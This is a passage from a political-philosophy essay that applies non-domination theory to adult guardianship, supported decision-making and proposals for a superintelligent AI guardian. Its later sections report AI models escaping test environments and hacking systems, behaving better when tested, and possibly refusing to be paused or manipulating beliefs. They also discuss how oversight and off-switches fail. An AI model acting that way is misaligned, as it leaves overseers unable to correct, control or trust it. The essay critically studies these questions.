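His second remedy is for disabled people to help write and apply the rules. Former patients could sit and vote on the panels that review detention. Care homes could hold regular meetings where residents challenge the rules on meals and telephones, since courts ignore such small decisions. Disabled people's organisations could help draft the capacity test, for instance by advising on whether it should give more weight to emotion and less to reasoning.

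O'Shea argues that controlling these laws through elections is not enough, because some disabled people face barriers to voting, majorities can overlook minorities, and a good parliament does not stop a care worker from being a petty tyrant. Unlike the adults who write the rules for parents, disabled people who write these laws could later be subject to them. For example, a woman who has been in hospital with psychosis may well go back.

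A committee member may be a poor representative of a ward who cannot speak and has never lived outside an institution. The most articulate people will tend to join committees, and wards under the widest powers will be the least likely to. Participation in committees is therefore a good way to improve the rules, but it cannot replace an outsider who visits the ward.

### Article 12 and the case against guardians

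Many disability campaigners want to abolish guardianship rather than improve it. They rely on Article 12 of the UN *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2006), under which disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity here means having one's decisions recognised in law. Article 12 also obliges states to support people who need help making decisions.

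The committee that monitors the convention gave the strongest reading of it in its first *General Comment* (2014). It told states to replace guardianship with supported decision-making, in which other people help a disabled adult decide but do not decide for her. It said that states that keep both systems do not comply. The committee rejected functional tests of mental capacity as well as diagnostic ones, because assessors apply them mainly to disabled people and cannot reliably judge how anyone's mind works. If nobody can find out what a person wants even after serious effort, the committee requires others to follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not her best interests.

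Michael Bach and Lana Kerzner, whom O'Shea discusses, would recognise a person's legal capacity whenever someone who knows her can see a will or intention in her actions. Gerard Quinn argues that equal respect includes the freedom to make one's own mistakes. Chain-smokers keep the right to refuse treatment, and it is fair to ask why a man with a learning disability should have to prove that he reasons better than they do.

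Defenders of guardianship reply that without it some people would come to serious harm. Some abolitionists would let a supporter go against a person's wishes in an emergency, if helping to carry them out would amount to civil or criminal negligence. O'Shea points out that this is a high bar, so supporters would have to tolerate a good deal of self-destructive behaviour and even help with it. Matthé Scholten and Jakov Gather argued in 2018 that states should combine support with capacity assessment, and let others decide only when a person lacks capacity even with support. Defenders of guardianship also point to the safeguards in Article 12, which require measures to be proportionate, to last for the shortest possible time and to undergo regular independent review. They think these safeguards make most sense if some people may still decide for others. The committee reads them as limits on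 support.

Abolitionists and their opponents both accept that somebody must decide about treatment for a woman in a coma. They disagree about whether that person should go by what she would have wanted or by what is good for her. The main dispute is over people like the woman in *Re E*, who clearly express a wish that may lead to their death. A republican theory alone does not settle her case, because a power to feed her against her will could in principle be well controlled, and the theory leaves open how much weight her refusal should have against her life. It does support the abolitionists in the many cases where a guardian controls a person's money, friendships and meals although she could manage them with help.

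Canada ratified the convention but reserved the right to keep substitute decision-makers. Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019 removed guardianship for most or all disabled adults. Ireland abolished its wardship system in 2023 and now offers arrangements ranging from an assistant who explains things, to a co-decision-maker, to a representative whom a court appoints as a last resort. The Irish scheme is the easiest of these to defend on republican grounds, because officials have to show that a smaller power would not be enough.

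### When supporters dominate

In 2015 Texas became the first American state to pass a law on supported decision-making agreements, and many others have followed. A woman with a learning disability might choose her brother as her supporter. He can collect information, explain the options and help her tell the bank what she wants, but he has no legal authority to decide for her.

He can still have a great deal of power. If he is the only person who explains her letters, he can leave out an option or describe it badly, which is interference on Pettit's definition, and she may not find out. He can also make his help depend on her agreeing with him. Because the decision is officially hers, nobody will think of checking it, as with hidden foster care.

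The philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis compared a good supporter to a prosthesis, an aid that carries out the person's own thinking as an artificial leg carries out her walking. In *Supported Decision-Making: Non-Domination Rather than Mental Prosthesis* (2023), Allison McCarthy and Dana Howard argue that non-domination is the better model. Unlike an artificial leg, a supporter such as a brother usually has opinions about what the person should do. He cannot keep them all out of his explanations, and she may want his advice. He can therefore share his opinions, provided that he cannot impose them on her with impunity.

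This makes the supporter's position as important as his good faith. The UN committee would let people refuse support, and end or change it at any time. That helps the sister only if someone else can support her, so she needs at least one other person who knows her well and does not depend on her brother. Someone outside the family should also ask her now and then, without him in the room, how the arrangement is working. American guardians usually have to file accounts with a court, while most supporters file nothing. A state that turned guardians into supporters and also stopped checking them could give a ward more legal rights but leave her former guardian in control.

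## A benevolent AI as guardian over adults

The guardians discussed so far are people or public bodies, and somebody else could in principle remove any of them. Some computer scientists have suggested a guardian for all of humanity that nobody could remove, a machine far more capable than any human being, known as a *superintelligence*. No such machine exists yet, but the proposals test republican theory in a way that no human family can, because their starting assumption is that the guardian's kindness is real and lasting.

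### A nanny or a mother

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, feared that new technology would let small groups do enormous damage and that governments would be too slow to prevent it. He proposed an AI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and command of a vast number of robots. Its built-in goals would include ending disease and scarcity and stopping anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI, which he hoped researchers would by then know how to build safely. Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny watches over children while they grow up "and then goes away". He called the idea odious but thought it might be necessary in the way government is.

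Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, told a conference in August 2025 that people should stop trying to dominate AI and instead give it a "maternal instinct" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). According to Entrepreneur, he said that a mother and her baby are the only model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and admitted that he did not know how to build such an instinct. Hinton has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* explains that he recommends the maternal model because he thinks more powerful AI is coming anyway.

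A baby has less control than Hinton suggests. Her crying brings her mother, but the mother decides what to do next, and will hold her still for an injection even if she screams. The baby can influence her mother only because her mother already cares, and societies still need laws against neglect. Hinton also gives up the control that adults normally have over those who work for them. TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that he wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "an assistant is someone you can fire", whereas nobody can fire their mother. For a republican, the main objection to the proposal is that people could not fire the AI.

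### Sparrow's objection and Luck's reply

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow uses Pettit's theory to make that objection. He starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Researchers who take the danger of superintelligence seriously mostly look for ways to make it friendly. Sparrow replies that friendliness would not reduce its power over us, and that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". Like the kind master's slave, we would do as we liked only because the machine let us.

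Sparrow thinks that people under a friendly AI's power would not be free even if it asked them what they wanted before it acted. Power is compatible with freedom, he argues, only when it is "hostage to reason", which means that rulers must listen to reasons and people must be able to stop rulers who fail to convince them. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but most writers on superintelligence assume that such a machine could defeat any human attempt to limit it. We would also fail the eyeball test with it. Sparrow expects that people would try to please the machine, as dogs please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might respond. He concludes that this prospect gives us strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

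Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, but denies that this must be bad. He points out that Sparrow's argument applies equally to God, whom nobody could overthrow either, so anyone who would like God to exist must reject one of its premises. Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which luxury corrupts humanity, which then decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. If our AI cannot act against our interests, the attack succeeds, but if it can, it stops us. The second outcome is better, so Luck argues that we should want to be as free as possible, but not so free that a well-motivated agent could never stop us from doing wrong. He cites Gheaus's defence of parents as a familiar case of justified domination, while granting that adults are not vulnerable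 in the way children are.

Luck's example justifies a narrower power than guardianship. His AI stops people from killing others, which governments already claim the power to do, and it does not need to manage anyone's life for their own good. His argument also depends on our having "the right kind of agent", and the people under the AI could not remove it if it turned out to be the wrong kind. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would qualify.

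### Why competent adults are different

Nobody doubts that a competent adult can be dominated, so she can object to a superintelligent guardian unless its greater intelligence gives her the status of a child. Goertzel comes close to saying that it does when he compares the job of his AI nanny to that of a clever, friendly person supervising a room full of chimps. But a four-year-old needs a guardian because she cannot yet run her own life, not because her mother would run it better. If being less clever were enough, any adult could be made the ward of a cleverer one. The political philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from knowing more than other people to having a right to command them the "expert/boss fallacy".

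Goertzel could answer that technology will make the world too dangerous to leave to ordinary people's judgement. That danger may be a good reason to stop people from building plague viruses, but it does not justify deciding for them where they live.

The developing-agent defence does not help either. Goertzel borrows it when he says that the nanny would protect us while we "grow up" collectively. But children outgrow their parents' power and then run their own lives, whereas his nanny must pass control to a more intelligent AI. No adult alive at the start would live to see the handover unless human lifespans were greatly extended. A later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would permanently prevent the Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence.

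Adults' interests include deciding how to live, so a guardian that served them would mostly leave them alone. Goertzel gives his AI nanny a strong inhibition against any action that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. This protects majorities but does little for someone with an unpopular religion, and the nanny itself would have to predict what the majority would oppose. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, raises the same problem for less powerful systems. It leaves open when a system may resist what a user says she wants for the sake of her long-term good, and whether individuals, companies or democratic institutions should define that good.

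Oversight is harder still. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) imagines a superintelligence with a narrow, constitutionally limited task. Humans may override or dissolve it, its mandate needs regular renewal, and it at least tries to do its job. Rost tests this arrangement for legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, non-domination, limited scope and resilience, and finds built-in failures on four. The other two, accountability and openness to correction, depend on solving technical problems that nobody has yet solved.

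His explanation is that every check on a powerful institution requires overseers who can judge its work. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to a legislature that can change its mandate or replace its leaders, so when one check is weak, others can make up for it. But if nobody can evaluate what the AI guardian does, every check weakens at once. A court that sees only the social worker's file has a similar problem, but it could get an independent report, whereas nobody could write one about the AI guardian.

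Rost considers the objection that he has built this result into his case by stipulating a machine that outthinks its overseers. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, which shows that the tests can be passed. The objection still has some force, because his verdict on public justification, at least, depends on whether people could never follow the machine's reasoning or merely lack the tools to read it. If better tools would be enough, some oversight might be possible.

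A child can leave home at eighteen, and an adult can sometimes escape a bad government by emigrating, but nobody could escape a guardian that watched the whole world.

### Whether built-in kindness is a constraint

Defenders of a friendly AI can reply that it would have no power to harm us *at will*, because it could never want to harm us. The same reply fails for loving parents, because their love protects a child only while it lasts. But an engineer might be able to make sure that an AI always stays friendly, whereas nobody can make sure that a parent stays loving.

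Sparrow's answer to this is not entirely consistent. He says that a machine guaranteed never to want to harm us would still dominate us, since it could harm us if it wanted to. Yet he also says that human freedom requires a machine that *could not* act against our interests, presumably because its design would prevent it from ever wanting to. This second claim implies that a disposition can count as a constraint if it is fixed firmly enough. Sparrow doubts that a machine with such limits would be an agent at all. Luck replies that most people are agents even though they cannot form a wish to torture a child for fun.

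How firmly an AI's care for us is fixed depends partly on how that care works. In October 2026, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), Hinton said that an AI able to rewrite its own code should be built so that it would not want to remove its care for us. He argued that a mother may wish she could sleep through her baby's crying, but would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. The care would then depend on the wish to keep it, and both could change. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) more strictly requires that care come before the machine's own reward, so that no gain towards its other goals could make it worthwhile to cross the boundary that care sets. That would be an improvement on affection, which other desires can outweigh.

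Nobody knows how to build either version reliably. The philosopher Paul Thagard, cited by TechCentral.ie, argues that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry and physiology, so there is no reason to expect software to acquire them by analogy. Goertzel hoped that his AI nanny would be much easier to build than a friendly superintelligence, but Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected, in a paper summarised by GreaterWrong, that a safe nanny would require solving most of the same problems.

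Current AI systems do not reliably stay within their limits. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped closed test environments and hacked into other systems. Goertzel told Egan that the models were amoral rather than evil and were only trying to complete their goals, and he thought the incidents showed why AI needs to care about people. They also show how far engineers are from building an AI whose disposition nobody need worry about. Testing may not settle whether a system has such a disposition. Hinton warns of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests, in which a system detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

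Even if engineers solve all this, it still matters who can change the machine's values afterwards. If the machine can, we depend on its continuing to choose not to. If its makers can, they have power over everyone it governs. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that when the values built into an AI coerce its users, the main coercer is whoever chose those values, and the AI is only the means. If nobody can change the values, any mistake in them is permanent. Sparrow warns that a machine's fixed idea of our interests could come to differ from our actual interests. Goertzel answered only "Oops" when he imagined a critic asking what would happen if somebody discovered a fatal flaw just after the nanny was switched on.

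Built-in kindness is therefore most defensible in a machine whose values are correct, permanent and open to inspection. Such a machine might pass the interest test, which would matter a great deal for a small child. Competent adults would still have a complaint of usurpation if it made their decisions for them, even if it always decided well. Its designers could build in a commitment to leave those decisions to the people concerned, but the firmer that commitment, the less the machine would be a guardian.

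A different argument relies on the machine's self-interest. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) predicts that a very powerful AI would behave like a rational autocrat and look after people because it benefits from what they produce. It might limit its own power, as rulers sometimes have, so that its subjects feel safe enough to invest. Such limits would reduce domination if the AI could not undo them. Otherwise, we would be only as secure as a slave whose owner feeds him well because he is valuable.

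### Authorising the guardian and dismissing it

People might instead choose the guardian and keep the power to dismiss it, just as Andrea chose Bob to hold the key to her alcohol cupboard and can get it back. But Andrea's choice binds only her, while a vote to install an AI guardian would also bind the people who voted against it and those not yet born. Goertzel expects that somebody would either install the nanny without permission or get the most powerful governments to agree on it, and in neither case would each person consent for themselves. A 200-year term would also leave later generations under a plan that they never wrote and could not revise, so the people living under the guardian would need to renew its authorisation regularly.

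The adults must also be able to end the guardianship in practice. Rost argues that an override is not enough if people cannot use it against a machine more capable than they are. If the machine steps down only because it is willing to, this reply reduces to the previous one. Roman dictators did step down, and Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resigned after sixteen days. But the office had a six-month limit, and Rost points out that a dictator lived among people who could hold him to it and punish him for staying on.

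An AI's good intentions may even give it a reason to refuse to be paused. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI whose goal is to increase human power. The paper tests a simple version in a small simulated world and describes the approach as promising. It also says that such a system might sometimes manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to be paused, and that it is unclear whether this would be undesirable, since it would happen only when it increased human power overall. For a republican it is undesirable, because people lack the power to dismiss a guardian that decides when they may do so.

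According to *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), an AI with a strong sense of its own dignity and projects would tend to resist arbitrary interference, while a subordinate one would be easier to control but also easier to push into unsafe behaviour. With an obedient guardian, the power to give it orders would matter more than the power to dismiss it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that the few people in control of an obedient and sufficiently advanced AI would hold unprecedented power, and that plausibly nobody can be trusted with so much. A company's board would therefore be a poor choice to hold the power to switch such a guardian off.

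People could also lose the ability to manage without the guardian. Suppose a city lets an AI allocate its hospital beds for a year. The council has a real power to dismiss it, much like the power to sack a contractor, because it can turn the AI off and the old allocation staff still work there. Ten years later, the staff have retired and the hospitals have rebuilt their wards around the system. The council still has the legal power to turn it off, but people would die if it did.

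Rost describes how a narrow mandate could widen by similar steps. A legislature sees the machine doing well and gives it more to do. A crisis tempts people to let it act outside its mandate and approve this afterwards. Because problems overlap, someone can always argue for moving the boundary. Each step may be lawful and even sensible. Revocable authorisation can therefore work for a limited system, as long as people keep the skill to replace the system and can refuse to renew its authorisation without disaster. It fails for the guardian Goertzel and Hinton have in mind, because the guardian's advantage over us also makes the off switch unreliable.

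### Several systems instead of one

If no human institution is strong enough to check a superintelligence, another superintelligence might be. Rost suggests that several systems with different goals could check each other, which would address the danger of everything depending on one machine. He doesn't develop the idea, however, and counts non-domination among the problems that still need new theory.

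If there were several AI systems, one could explain to a court what another was doing, which would partly make up for the court's limits. If people could also move from one system's care to another's, they would have something like the temporary exit Gheaus wants for a girl who can stay with her godmother.

For several AI guardians to check one another, they would need to be about equally strong and independent of each other. Three copies of one model, or three models that one company trained in similar ways, might all make the same mistake. At least one system would also need a reason to take a person's side against the others, as a child's lawyer has. The systems would have to avoid joining forces against that person the way two parents can against a child.

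Even if all this held, people would depend on a balance they did not control. Small countries have sometimes stayed independent because two empires each preferred an independent country to one ruled by the other. This was better than conquest, but it left the small countries worrying about the next treaty. Several systems are safer than one, but adults would be free under them only if they could control the balance themselves, for instance by deciding which system may act and withdrawing a system's resources when it fails them.

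### An adviser that people can ignore

Much of the benefit these proposals promise comes from the machine's information, and people could get a good deal of that benefit from an AI that only advises them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Rost discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, but required warnings about its limitations and did not let its predictions determine a sentence. This arrangement works as long as judges can form their own views. They had good reason to do so here, because later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers.

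An AI that only advises people can still interfere with them. Suppose a forty-year-old nurse asks a chatbot how she could become a musician, and it leaves out a conservatoire that takes older students because its designers want it to protect users' long-term welfare. On Pettit's definition, this is interference because it misrepresents her options, even if the designers are right that she would regret going. They have much less power over her than a guardian would, since she can ask a friend or another chatbot. They would have more if every chatbot had the same policy, or if she needed the chatbot's approval for a loan.

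People must also remain able to reject the advice. A planning office might let officers accept an AI's recommendation with one click but require them to write a two-page explanation to overrule it. If hardly anyone overrules it after a few years, the advice may simply be good. The office could check by occasionally slipping in a recommendation that it knows to be wrong. If the officers approve that too, they are no longer making the decisions.
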